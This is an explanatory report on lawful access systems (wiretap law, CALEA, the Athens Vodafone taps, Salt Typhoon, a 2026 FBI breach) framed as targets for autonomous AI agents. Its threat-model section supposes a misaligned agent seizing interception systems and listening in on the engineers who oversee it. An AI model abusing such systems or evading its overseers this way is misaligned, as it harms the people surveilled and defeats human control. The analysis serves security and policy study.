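# Lawful access systems as targets for autonomous AI agents

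## What are lawful access mechanisms, and who might misuse them?

Lawful access is any arrangement by which authorities obtain private communications or data with legal authorization. For example, a phone company copies a suspect's calls to the police, or a software maker hands over the key to a suspect's laptop. People without legal authorization have also used these arrangements. Intruders tapped phones in Athens in 2004 and 2005 through a mobile network's wiretap function, and a Chinese hacking group known as Salt Typhoon later reached the systems that large US carriers use to carry out wiretap orders. AI systems can now carry out long tasks on computers with little human direction, which raises the newer question of whether an AI agent acting against its overseers' wishes would gain more from lawful access than from the many other ways into a computer system.

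### Four kinds of access

Lawful interception is a function built into a communications network that copies a named target's traffic to an authorised agency. It is used most often in drug cases, where detectives obtain an order against a suspected dealer's mobile phone and follow the calls and texts as they happen. Narcotics was the most serious offence in 51 percent of US wiretap applications in 2025, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Carriers can also supply pen register and trap-and-trace data, which show whom a target communicates with but not the content.

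An agency that copies an end-to-end encrypted message cannot read it, and neither can the service that carries it, because only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt it. Exceptional access is a design that lets authorities read encrypted data that only its users could otherwise read, often with a key held by a third party. BitLocker, the drive encryption feature in Windows, is a mild everyday example. Microsoft recommends that users store a key on its servers in case they forget the password, and it gives such keys to the FBI under court orders about twenty times a year, according to the security writer Bruce Schneier's *Entries Tagged "FBI"*. Users can decline and keep the key themselves. In the 1990s the Clinton administration wanted a more systematic version called the Clipper Chip, a component for communications devices that would have sent a copy of each session's key to the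 government to hold in escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* (2025) attributes the chip's failure to design flaws that would have let people disable the escrow. Police and cryptographers still dispute whether anyone can keep such a key from people who would misuse it.

Lawful hacking means breaking into a target's device under legal authority by exploiting flaws already in its software. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to gain access the owner did not grant. A zero-day is a flaw that is unknown to the maker or has no fix yet. Most police forces do not write exploits but buy forensic extraction tools, which are commercial products that unlock a seized device or copy its data. Typically, a lab technician connects a suspect's locked phone to the tool. Costs vary widely. The cryptographer Bart Preneel recounts in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026) that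 the FBI paid a company about $900,000 in 2016 to open an iPhone after the San Bernardino attack, and that a Cambridge researcher showed six months later how to do it with $100 of equipment.

The remaining kind needs no special technology. Police send a subpoena, warrant or court order to a company that already holds the data. They commonly request call records, which show who called whom, for how long, and through which cell towers. In an emergency data request, police ask for user data without a court order, on the ground that someone is in immediate danger. The European Commission's *Roadmap for lawful and effective access to data for law enforcement* (2025) cites a Spanish investigation, solved in 2019, in which stored location data led police to a missing young woman and placed the suspect in the same area.

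### The path of a wiretap order

To get a US wiretap order, an investigator needs a more senior official's authorisation and must apply to a judge in writing, under oath. The U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications* requires the application to describe the crime, the phone or line, the kind of communications sought and the person, if known. It must also explain why ordinary investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous, and disclose earlier applications against the same people or places. The judge decides without the target's involvement, and must find probable cause that the person has committed, is committing or is about to commit a listed offence, that the tap will capture communications about it, and, in most cases, that the line is connected to the offence or the suspect. An order lasts at most thirty days,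 but the judge can extend it if the investigator applies again.

The agency then takes the order to the carrier. The Code of Federal Regulations requires both legal permission from the court and internal permission under the carrier's own procedures, and a carrier employee must personally intervene before the tap goes live. A senior officer at the carrier is responsible for the process. The network copies the target's traffic at an intercept access point and delivers it to the agency's collection equipment. For ordinary telephone networks, data identifying each call must arrive within eight seconds at least 95 percent of the time. A carrier may hire a "trusted third party" to do this work, but the FCC, the US communications regulator, still holds the carrier responsible.

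A wiretap produces several sets of records. The carrier's responsible employee signs a certificate giving the number tapped, the start time, the officer who presented the order, the person who signed it and the type of interception. The carrier keeps the certificate for a reasonable period of its choosing. The judge seals the application and the order, and seals the recordings once the order expires. The court's custodians must keep all of these for at least ten years. The judge has notice served on the people named in the order within ninety days of the tap's end, unless prosecutors show good cause for delay. Judges and prosecutors also report each criminal wiretap to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, which reports to Congress every June. These counts leave out foreign intelligence wiretaps, according to U.S. Courts' summary, *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026).

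In an emergency, specially designated officers may start a tap before a judge has seen the case, but they must apply for an order within forty-eight hours. An emergency is a case where someone faces death or serious injury, or where a conspiracy involves national security or organised crime.

Nearly all the safeguards in this procedure apply to requests made through official channels. Carriers must also log unauthorised interceptions and tell the affected police agencies when they discover one, but they can log only what their staff notice. If someone operates the copying function directly, no judge has a record of the tap and no prosecutor is required to report it.

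### CALEA and the duties in Europe

Wiretapping once needed little from the phone company beyond access to a wire. By the early 1990s, digital switching and mobile phones had made authorised taps harder to carry out, and police feared losing the ability to wiretap. Congress responded with the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA, 1994), which requires carriers to be able to conduct court-ordered wiretaps. A carrier must be able to isolate one subscriber's communications, supply call-identifying data, and deliver both to a site the government chooses. It must do so unobtrusively, protecting other customers' privacy and the secrecy of the surveillance. Carriers must also be able to run many taps at once, up to a number that the Attorney General estimates and publishes.

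The act does not let police dictate a particular design, and it exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. Carriers need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless they supplied the encryption and can undo it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2009), the FCC extended the act's duties in 2005 to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary phone network, and a federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006.

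The computer scientist Matt Blaze told a congressional hearing in 2025 that these requirements had barely changed in three decades, while the networks they apply to had changed completely. *Arguing Against CALEA* (Schneier, 2025) quotes his testimony, in which he argued that this had enlarged the attack surface, meaning the points at which an unauthorised party could try to enter or misuse a system. Illegal phone tapping once required specialised work on telephone equipment, but by Blaze's account it has become an ordinary computer break-in.

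Europe has comparable duties but no single law like CALEA. The EU's Council adopted a resolution on interception in January 1995, on the 17th, and Preneel notes that engineers later wrote interception into the standards for third-generation mobile networks. The binding obligations are national, and the European Commission calls them fragmented. Some member states hold messaging apps to the same interception duties as telephone companies, while others exempt them. Rules on how long companies must store call and location records also differ between countries, because the EU's Court of Justice struck down the common directive in 2014. The Commission has asked an expert group to assess ways for police to read encrypted data without weakening security. The group's conclusions are due in 2026, according to the Commission's page *Encryption*.

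### The law enforcement case

Societies have long let police open private papers and listen to private calls once a judge approves, and officials who defend lawful access argue that new technology should not change this. Darrin Jones, an FBI official, warned of "lawless spaces" on the internet that investigators cannot readily enter even with a valid warrant, and called for legislation requiring large technology companies to design strong encryption that still permits lawful access. FBI officials tend to reject the word "backdoor" and say they want a front door, used openly under court orders. *The FBI Wants You to Know It Has Not Changed Its Position*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Katie Noyes, an FBI section chief, said the bureau supports encryption but wants it "managed in a way, much like in telecommunications".

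The European Commission argues for lawful access on the grounds that around 85 percent of criminal investigations rely on electronic evidence and that requests to service providers tripled between 2017 and 2022. It also reports that about 97 percent of mobile messages now travel through apps and that between 60 and 80 percent of messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so a tap on the phone network misses most of what people write. The Commission's main example is EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with organised crime, which it presents as one of few successes. French and Dutch investigators hacked the network in 2020 and read millions of messages as criminals sent them, and some of those messages let police prevent imminent violence. Hacking is not a general solution, though, because finding unknown flaws and turning them into usable access can take an unacceptable amount of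 time, along with a lot of skill and money, according to the FBI.

US court figures support part of this. Judges authorised 1,735 wiretaps in 2025, and the reports on them recorded 5,633 arrests by the end of the year. Investigators encountered encryption in 525 of the taps and could not read the messages in 486 of those, or about 93 percent. The real number of encrypted taps is probably higher, since prosecutors had filed no usable report on 329 of the orders. The figures do not count the investigations that failed as a result. Wiretaps fell 24 percent in a year, but this is weak evidence about encryption because the Drug Enforcement Administration accounts for most of the fall and attributes its own drop to a backlog it cleared in 2024.

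The need for lawful access looks real, but its size is uncertain, and official counts call for caution. *FBI 'Grossly Inflated' Statistics on Investigations Stymied by Encrypted Smartphones* (MacRumors, 2018) reports that the FBI badly overcounted the locked phones it could not open. Preneel puts the true figure for 2017 far below the claimed 7,800. The bureau acknowledged the error but maintained that the problem was serious. A law article whose abstract Schneier (2026) reprints in *End-to-End Encryption and "Going Dark"* distinguishes five ways end-to-end encryption works in practice and concludes that it blocks lawful access much less uniformly than people assume.

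### What the four kinds have in common

Lawful access usually works without the target's knowledge. A wiretap that the target could detect would be useless, so the legal specification requires secrecy. Companies can also answer records requests without telling the target. Seized phones are a partial exception, because the owner usually knows the police have the device but may not know what a tool has copied from it.

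A single lawful access mechanism can reach many targets. A carrier's interception system can reach any of its subscribers, and a trusted third party may run interception for several carriers. The recovery keys stored on one server can unlock many laptops, and one extraction tool works on every phone that has the flaw it exploits.

People comply with lawful access requests because the requests carry legal authority. A carrier's staff check that an order is valid but do not reinvestigate the case. The FCC's *CALEA System Security and Integrity (SSI) Policies & Procedures Plan* (2024), a checklist for carriers, includes a contact whom police can reach at any time. Of the access mechanisms, hacking depends least on this compliance because an exploit needs nobody's consent, but legal authority still lets police buy the tools openly and use the results in court.

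Investigators need these properties, and anyone else who gains control of the system gets them as well.

### Three possible abusers

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and which losses matter. For lawful access, the familiar attacker is a state or criminal working without AI, such as a foreign intelligence service trying to intercept a minister's calls or a thief trying to steal someone's account data. All the older cases of abuse involve attackers of this kind, who have limited staff and time and something to lose if caught.

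A person may instead have autonomous AI agents do the work. These are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions on computers with little human direction. The agents may add speed, persistence or skill, but a person still chose the aim, and police can in principle find and prosecute that person.

A misaligned agent is one that pursues aims its developer and user did not intend. If it broke into an interception system, it would do so without anyone having asked it to. The threat of prosecution would not deter it the way it deters people, and it would have most reason to evade its own overseers. Such an attack can be hard to distinguish from a human-directed one, for instance when a user gives an agent a legitimate task and it breaks rules to finish. An investigator who sees only the traces in a carrier's network may be unable to tell which kind of intruder left them.

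Oversight of an AI system is how people observe, correct and stop it. Developers and operators log what an agent does and have people or other software read the logs and flag trouble. They can change the agent's instructions, retrain it or withdraw its permissions, and they can shut it down as long as they control the accounts and computers it runs on. Much of this depends on people talking. An engineer who sees an alarming log entry calls a colleague or messages a manager, and those calls and messages may pass through networks and companies that already have to answer lawful access requests.

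## What happened in the Athens wiretap of 2004–2005?

In the summer of 2004 someone took control of the wiretap function inside Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier, and used it for nearly seven months to tap senior members of the Greek government. Investigators worked out how the taps operated but could not determine with certainty who ran them. The fullest technical account is *The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by the computer scientists Prevelakis and Spinellis in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. They worked from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee, which they obtained through a freedom of information request.

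### The taps and the fault that exposed them

The intruders tapped about 100 phones, including those of Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis and his wife; the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice; the mayor of Athens; and Greece's European commissioner. Other targets were senior civil servants, naval staff, journalists, peace activists, members of civil rights groups and an employee of the US embassy.

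The intruders worked from inside the telephone exchanges, the large computers that connect one phone to another. Encryption protects a mobile call over the radio link but not within the carrier's core network, so the exchanges handle conversations unencrypted. Whenever a target made or received a call, the exchange sent a copy of the conversation to one of fourteen prepaid "shadow" phones, where the intruders could listen to it and probably record it. Text messages to the same phones gave the target's location and other details of the call. Nobody has found any recordings, and it is unknown how many of the calls anyone listened to.

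A Greek minister later said the tapping began in June 2004, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017). Prevelakis and Spinellis date only the preparations to June, when someone registered the first shadow phones. On their timeline, the intruders installed the software in three exchanges between 4 and 10 August and began entering target numbers on 9 August, four days before the opening ceremony of the Athens Olympics. They added a fourth exchange in October but did not use it until January 2005, when they set up two test numbers there.

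A software update that the intruders made to that fourth exchange on 24 January 2005 led to their discovery. The update interfered with the forwarding of text messages. Messages from another operator's customers went undelivered, which triggered an automatic failure report. Vodafone treated the problem as an odd but fairly harmless fault and sent the data to Ericsson, the Swedish company that had made the exchanges.

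Ericsson's engineers examined the exchange's memory dumps, which are copies of all its programs and data saved at regular intervals. They found two areas holding the tapped numbers, and then the unauthorised programs, which they reconstructed as roughly 6,500 lines of code. Investigators used earlier dumps to establish when the taps had run and who had called whom. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin pointed out in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007) that logs like these are not necessarily kept for security purposes, so he thought everyone who designs or operates such systems should study the case.

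### How the evidence was lost

Ericsson told Vodafone about the software on 4 March 2005. Vodafone's technicians isolated it on 7 March, and the next day the chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, ordered them to remove it. He later explained that "the company had to react immediately". Prevelakis and Spinellis think removing it was the most damaging mistake of the inquiry. If the software had kept running, police could have watched the shadow phones, located them by their radio signals and perhaps caught the people holding them. Shutting it down almost certainly warned the intruders. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) reports that the head of the Greek intelligence service told investigators much the same.

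According to the timeline, the shadow phones made no calls after 4 March, three days before the technicians touched the software. The phones may still have been receiving copied conversations, so the lack of calls proves little, but the intruders may have learned of the discovery before the shutdown could have warned them.

Vodafone lost other evidence through routine operations. The exchanges kept their logs of operators' commands for only five days because the logs shared disk space with billing records, which Vodafone considered more important. In July 2005, with the investigation under way, the company upgraded two of the three servers that controlled access to the exchange management system. The upgrade wiped their access logs, and the company had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy. It also destroyed the visitors' books covering the January update when their six-month retention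 period ended.

Vodafone had reported the wiretap to the prime minister's office and the minister of public order rather than directly to the police or to ADAE, the independent authority for communications privacy. The police could have impounded the equipment, but they mostly interviewed employees and accepted what Vodafone gave them, apparently because they feared disrupting the phone network.

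### Nothing to check the taps against

Ericsson's interception product had two parts. One sat in the exchange and copied the calls. The other was a management system, in which the carrier's staff entered each court order and started the tap. The management system kept a list of requested taps, and the part in the exchange kept a list of running taps. An audit could compare the two lists to find any running tap that matched no request, which was a good sign that someone had started it without authority.

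Vodafone had the part of the interception system that copies calls, but had not bought the optional management system. The copying part had arrived in early 2003 with a general upgrade of the exchange software, as Ericsson said in an accompanying letter. According to The Intercept, Greece at that time had no law for taps of this kind. The decree setting out the procedure took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Koronias ordered the software removed.

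The exchanges could therefore tap any subscriber, while the carrier had no record of requests and no staff responsible for the function. No taps should have been running, but nobody was checking. A company can easily overlook a feature it does not use in its security work. The intruders needed only the copying function to be present, and their software started it directly, without the management system that would have kept a record.

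Buying the second half might not have stopped the intruders. The exchange normally enters each tapped number in a register, but the intruders' software kept its numbers in a separate area of memory, hidden from the rest of the exchange. The software also appears to have altered the command that technicians would have used to list running programs. An audit that relied on the register would have compared the court orders with an incomplete list and found nothing wrong. Ericsson's engineers found the software because they examined copies of the memory away from the exchange. Prevelakis and Spinellis therefore recommend regular audits, with logs protected from rogue software, for example by a separate monitoring computer.

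Vodafone had no independent record of which taps were authorised, and it relied on the compromised machine to report which taps were running. The management system would have provided that record but done little to reduce the reliance on the compromised machine. It would still have given intruders more to evade and a greater chance of making a mistake.

### The death of Costas Tsalikidis

On 9 March 2005, the day after the removal order, the mother of Costas Tsalikidis found him dead in his apartment. He was 38 and managed network planning at Vodafone Greece, where he had been responsible for accepting Ericsson's software for the company. About a month earlier, he had told his fiancée that leaving the job was a matter of life and death. The timing has led some to suspect that he had helped the intruders and others that he had discovered them, but neither theory has been established.

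A Greek prosecutor closed the first inquiry into his death in June 2006, finding no sign of a crime against him but concluding that the death was causally linked to the wiretapping. In 2012 the family submitted new expert reports, and prosecutors reopened the case and ordered an exhumation. Laboratories found no drugs or poison but warned that the passage of time could explain this. They also found a broken bone in the neck, which can indicate strangulation, but could not tell whether it broke before or after death. The first autopsy had reported the bone intact, and the government argued that the exhumation itself could have broken it. Two of the three new coroners' reports concluded that the cause of death remained unclear. The prosecutor closed the case again in 2014 without addressing these conflicts.

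In November 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this second investigation had violated the right to life, which obliges states to investigate suspicious deaths effectively. It rejected the complaints about the first inquiry because the family had brought them too late. The judges called the evidence inconclusive, "suicide being only one of the possible explanations". They did not find that anyone had killed Tsalikidis, and the family had not accused the Greek state of causing his death.

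A Greek prosecutor then filed murder charges against unknown perpetrators. The infonews.ca headline *Greek phone executive’s death in wiretap case ruled murder* overstates this step, since such a charge opens a search for a culprit but does not establish that Tsalikidis was murdered. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, closed its examination in December 2020 after Greece reported on the measures it had taken (*Case of Tsalikidis and Others against Greece and 1 other case*, 2020). That decision concerned Greece's obligations and did not determine how Tsalikidis died.

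### Fines, a warrant and the American connection

ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006. A second Greek fine, of €19 million, appears in the source list of the podcast Darknet Diaries. Prevelakis and Spinellis had misgivings about punishing the carrier when the culprits were unlikely to be found, because companies that expect blame have a reason to keep quiet about intrusions. They preferred a system closer to aviation safety, in which outsiders continuously monitor manufacturers and operators. Their objection has some force, but Vodafone lost its logs through its own failing, not through anything the intruders did.

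The search for the culprits led investigators towards the US embassy. In February 2015 a Greek investigating magistrate issued an arrest warrant for William Basil, a former embassy employee, on espionage charges. According to Greek Reporter's *Warrant issued for former US embassy employee on Greek wiretapping scandal* (2015), he allegedly bought four phones in Piraeus in June 2004, three of which served as shadow phones. The Intercept identifies Basil as a CIA officer and, citing a confidential prosecutor's report, gives a slightly different account of the purchase, in which the shop's manager recognised a photograph of a member of Basil's family. A relative told The Intercept that Basil could not have done it. Statewatch's *Greece* notes that in October 2016 another prosecutor proposed putting Basil on trial. When the murder charges over Tsalikidis followed, infonews.ca reported that no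 investigation had yet named anyone responsible for the wiretapping.

The strongest evidence against the United States is a SIM card. According to The Intercept, investigators found that someone had moved it from a shadow phone to a phone registered to the US embassy, and they traced more than forty calls to and from embassy numbers. This ties the embassy to the equipment but does not identify who listened or who gave the orders. The location evidence is weaker, because the four antennas in central Athens that the shadow phones connected through covered a large area besides the embassy.

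The fullest account, and the hardest to check, comes from a former senior US intelligence official who spoke anonymously to The Intercept. The official said the Greek government had secretly agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA) tap suspected terrorists during the Olympics, on the understanding that the agency would remove its equipment afterwards. By the official's account, the NSA switched the system off but left it in place, then later switched it back on to tap Greek officials without telling the ambassador or the head of the CIA's Athens station. ADAE's records partly fit this account, since the intruders removed some of their software on 28 September 2004, after the Paralympics, and installed new software within a week. NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirm that the agency hacked Greek communications providers in preparation for the Games, and Papageorgiou (2020)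 describes close cooperation between the NSA and Greek intelligence on Olympic security. None of this evidence documents an order to tap the prime minister. The CIA and NSA declined to comment. American involvement looks likely, but the claim that the NSA ran a rogue operation rests mostly on one unnamed person.

### Weaknesses in other wiretap equipment

The Athens case is relevant to other carriers, even though Vodafone's interception product was only half installed, because later reviews found security problems in quite different interception systems.

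In *Can They Hear Me Now?* (2009), Micah Sherr and colleagues studied the standard interface through which US carriers deliver intercepted communications to police under CALEA. They showed experimentally that a person under surveillance could keep calls from being recorded by overloading the link to the police, and they proposed partial fixes. The attack is nearly the reverse of the one in Athens, because the target defeats the tap and no outsider gains control of it. It is relevant here because it suggests that the designers had not thought enough about hostile users.

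*Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* (2010), by Tom Cross, then a security researcher at IBM, came closer to the Greek case. Cross examined Cisco's interception design for its internet routers and found weaknesses in how the design verified who was requesting a tap. He also criticised the provisions for hiding taps from a carrier's own staff, which are meant to prevent employees from warning suspects but also make it harder for honest employees to notice an illegal tap. Cisco had already released a fix for one of the flaws in 2008, though carriers can be slow to install such fixes. The outside review was possible because Cisco had published its design openly, which few of its competitors had done.

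According to Susan Landau, a scholar of surveillance and security, former senior NSA official Richard George said that the agency tested CALEA-compliant switches before the Defense Department used them and found security problems in every one submitted. It is hard to say how bad this was without knowing how many switches the agency tested or how serious the problems were. The admission still carries weight because the NSA had no evident interest in disparaging wiretap equipment.

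Standards bodies were already divided over whether to build such functions. Telephone standards bodies considered wiretapping requirements in their work, but the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, decided in 2000 not to, partly because the extra complexity would tend to make systems less secure.

The Intercept describes a 2012 NSA presentation on exploiting other countries' lawful interception systems, which is better evidence of exploitation than the existence of a design flaw. The presentation named Mexico, Indonesia and Egypt among the countries of interest and referred to about sixty ways of recognising data from companies and industry groups that develop interception systems, including Ericsson. At least one intelligence agency therefore treated these systems as a regular category of target. The Athens taps came to light through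 a botched update. More careful intruders might have gone unnoticed, so the number of publicly known cases is probably a poor guide to the actual number.

### How much depended on insiders and rare skills

The Athens intruders needed expert knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges. The software was written in PLEX, a specialised language that few people could write, and the intruders changed 29 blocks of it on live machines without interrupting service. Much of the necessary knowledge was available in Athens, however. Intracom Telecom, a local company, had developed exchange software for Ericsson under contract for fifteen years, so many of its current and former programmers had the right background. One of the four exchanges was on Intracom's main site.

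The evidence for an insider is suggestive but incomplete. The Register (2007) reported that the intruders probably had physical access to control terminals at several exchanges. Prevelakis and Spinellis agree that inside help would have made the early stages much easier, but they found no conclusive proof of it and consider a remote intrusion possible. According to a state report, the last person to enter the exchange before the January fault had a visitor's badge. The book that might have identified the visitor is among the records Vodafone destroyed. The Intercept's anonymous source said that about 70 percent of the NSA's exploitation relies on human help, so a recruited employee would not be unusual if the agency was responsible, but that figure is not evidence that there was one.

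Rare expertise probably mattered more than the insider, but only part of the job required it. Ericsson had already supplied a function for copying calls, so the intruders did not have to invent one. The investigators' reconstruction suggests that the intruders spent much of their effort starting that function without its normal controls and hiding it from technicians who knew the equipment well. An intruder who wanted only a few days of access, or who faced a carrier that seldom checked, could succeed with less expertise.

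The case is therefore most relevant to attackers with a state's resources or a trusted insider, and only weakly relevant to an ordinary criminal of 2004. Its relevance to anyone else depends on how scarce the skills still are. Few people ever learned to program an Ericsson exchange, but the internet equipment that Cross studied was used around the world, and its interception design was public. If illegal phone tapping has become an ordinary computer break-in, as Blaze told Congress, many more people have the skills for it, and so do some AI systems.

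## What did Salt Typhoon and the 2026 FBI breach reach?

The Athens intruders had to master a rare make of telephone exchange. Salt Typhoon, the Chinese group that later reached US carriers' wiretap systems, worked largely through internet routers, which far more people understand. In February 2026 the FBI discovered intruders, possibly Salt Typhoon again, in one of its own systems, which held data collected under surveillance orders. In both US cases, the public record is much clearer about which systems the intruders entered than about what they did there.

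### What officials have confirmed about Salt Typhoon

The campaign became public in late 2024. The most careful official account is still a short statement that the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, issued on 13 November that year. The agencies said the intruders had stolen customers' call records from several carriers and obtained the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They said the intruders had also copied some information subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. This last admission matters most here because in it the US government confirmed a loss connected with lawful access.

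The statement named no carriers. Greig's *FBI investigating ‘suspicious activities’ on agency network following February incident* lists AT&T, Verizon and Lumen as victims and reports that the hackers specifically targeted the systems that US police agencies used for wiretaps. SOFX's *FBI Wiretap Network Breach May Have Exposed China’s Own U.S. Spy Operations* (2026) reports that the group breached all three major US mobile carriers between 2019 and 2024. That would include T-Mobile, which said in November 2024 that it had stopped the intruders before they reached customers' sensitive data.

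The campaign extended well beyond phone companies. The FBI counted more than 200 US organisations and 80 countries among its targets, according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026). These totals cover the whole espionage campaign, so they do not show that the hackers reached a wiretap system in each country. Officials have confirmed the loss of court-order information only in the United States.

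Published figures for the stolen call records vary too widely to be of much use. Politico's *FBI declares suspected Chinese hack of US surveillance system a ‘major cyber incident’* (2026) refers to records from millions of Americans, SOFX gives tens of millions, and a New York Times headline cited by Cantwell describes possible theft of data from almost every American. The hackers obtained the calls or texts of far fewer people. Officials' estimates reported in the press in 2024 and 2025 were mostly around a hundred. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers had retrieved call audio and the content of texts from this smaller group, and that the FBI had contacted its members. Officials left it to the carriers to notify the much larger group whose call records were stolen. The hackers targeted the calls of people including Donald Trump and JD Vance, who were then candidates for president and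 vice president.

US intelligence officials attribute the campaign with high confidence to China's Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency, according to ComplexDiscovery. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company, Sichuan Juxinhe Network Technology, for what it called direct involvement. China rejects such accusations as attempts to smear it.

### Did CALEA cause the breach?

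Many commentators blame CALEA, the 1994 wiretap law. Michael Bell, who runs the security company Suzu Labs, argues for example in CPO Magazine's *FBI Surveillance System Security Breach Declared a Major Cyber Incident* that Salt Typhoon compromised interception systems at AT&T and Verizon "by exploiting the telecom infrastructure that CALEA requires carriers to maintain". This claim treats three separate questions as one: how the hackers got into the carriers, whether they reached the interception systems, and what they gained there that they did not already have.

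The best public source on how the hackers got in is a joint advisory that US and allied security agencies issued in August 2025. In the passages that Cantwell quotes, the agencies warned that Chinese state hackers, including Salt Typhoon, target the "large backbone routers" of major carriers and modify them to keep long-term access. Backbone routers move traffic between the main parts of a network, and carriers would need them even if courts never ordered wiretaps. The agencies also said that the hackers had succeeded using publicly known flaws, and that no use of zero-days had been observed. This suggests that carriers had been slow to install fixes. No official has publicly identified interception equipment as the way into any carrier, so on present evidence the hackers did not get in through the wiretap capability that CALEA requires.

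The hackers reached systems connected with wiretap orders. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets' phone numbers* reports that investigators concluded this. Politico reports that the hackers could view FBI wiretap data, and the joint statement of November 2024 confirms that they copied court-order information. Early coverage was more tentative. Fortune's report in December 2024 described the information only as "targeted" and suggested that the hackers might have been trying to reach programs under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the law that governs wiretaps on suspected spies and terrorists. None of these accounts makes clear how many carriers' interception systems the hackers entered, or for how long.

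The least certain part is what the hackers gained from the interception systems. Someone who controls a carrier's routers and databases can already take call records and location data, and may be able to capture unencrypted traffic. Access to an interception system could add a ready-made way to copy one person's calls unobtrusively, as it did in Athens, and a record of whom the authorities are watching.

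The evidence that Salt Typhoon started its own wiretaps through a carrier's interception system is weak, and no public official account describes it doing so. The FBI and CISA listed the theft of private communications separately from the copying of court-order information and did not connect the two. Nextgov/FCW writes that the breach allowed the hackers to target the calls of Trump and Vance directly, and readers could easily conclude that they used the wiretap function, because the preceding sentence mentions interception systems. The hackers may have done so, but they may also have captured the calls elsewhere in the network.

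There is better evidence that the hackers learned something about surveillance targets. The information they copied may have been the surveillance orders or the data that carriers collected under them. Either would tend to show whom US investigators were interested in, unlike ordinary customer records.

How much of this gain to blame on CALEA is debatable. Courts ordered wiretaps long before the law passed in 1994, and any carrier that carries out an order must know whose line to tap, so repealing CALEA would not eliminate that information. But CALEA did require every carrier to keep a standing wiretap capability, which created the larger attack surface that Matt Blaze described to Congress. Salt Typhoon seems to have got in through ordinary weaknesses and then found additional information because of lawful access.

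Bell also complains that nobody required carriers to secure the wiretap capability against adversaries. Read literally, this is wrong, because carriers already have to control who activates a tap and report unauthorised ones. But these rules deal mainly with improper requests and dishonest staff, and they do little against an intruder who already controls the computers the staff use. Bell's complaint is more defensible if it means that the rules were designed to stop the wrong kind of attacker.

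### The carriers' assurances and the senators' doubts

At the end of December 2024, AT&T and Verizon acknowledged that Salt Typhoon had targeted them but said their networks were secure. Verizon said it had contained the incident, and AT&T said it could not detect any activity by state hackers at that time.

Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked both companies in June 2025 for documents to back this up. Both confirmed that Mandiant, which investigates computer intrusions, had carried out security assessments for them, but refused to hand them over. Cantwell then asked Mandiant, which did not provide them either, apparently because AT&T and Verizon claimed attorney-client privilege. According to Cantwell's letter, neither carrier had mentioned privilege when committee staff first asked.

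Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was also sceptical, and cautioned in December 2025 that the hackers were probably still inside US networks. The same month, a former head of the FCC's public safety bureau testified that carriers were unlikely to do enough "without a strong verification regime". By then the FCC had voted to rescind the security rules it adopted after the breach, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. In February 2026 Cantwell asked the committee's Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, to call the chief executives of AT&T and Verizon to a hearing. That month Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber intelligence official, said the Salt Typhoon threat was "still very much ongoing", according to SOFX.

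None of this proves that the hackers were still there. Cantwell had not seen the assessments, and the "mounting evidence" in the letter consists mostly of press reports and expert opinion. Machtinger's remark could refer to new attempts rather than continued access. But the carriers have not given outsiders any way to check their assurances, which were also narrow. AT&T's covered only what it could detect on a particular day, while the allied agencies were warning about hackers who alter routers to keep their access. Even if the hackers did remain somewhere in a network, they might no longer have been able to reach its interception system.

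The assessments that the carriers will not release might settle whether anyone operated the wiretap function, as well as the question of containment. Investigators who traced the hackers' movements inside AT&T and Verizon are among the few people likely to know. If the assessments cover this, they are the best evidence on whether Salt Typhoon repeated the Athens method.

### The FBI breach, from February to April 2026

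On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal log entries from a system on its own network, and it told Congress on 4 March. The Associated Press' *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activity on system holding sensitive surveillance information* quotes the notification, which describes an unclassified system containing "returns from legal process", the data that companies send back in answer to an order. The system held pen register and trap-and-trace returns, as well as personal details of people under investigation. At that stage the bureau had not determined how much the intruders had reached.

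Reporters soon linked the incident to more sensitive tools. A source told CNN that it involved the system the FBI uses to manage wiretaps and foreign intelligence surveillance warrants (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026, *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*). Greig identifies this system as the Digital Collection System Network, which connects the bureau's collection tools. SOFX narrows it to one component, DCS-3000 or Red Hook, which handles only pen register and trap-and-trace work. The public parts of the notices to Congress support SOFX's narrower account. They mention pen register returns but no recorded calls, and no official has said that the intruders could start or change a wiretap.

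Officials from the FBI, the NSA and CISA met at the White House in early March to discuss the breach. On 23 March senior Justice Department officials classified it as a "major incident" under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, and notified Congress around the end of the month. Agencies rarely use this label. Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, told Politico that she knew of no other time since at least 2020 that the bureau had applied it to a hack of its own systems.

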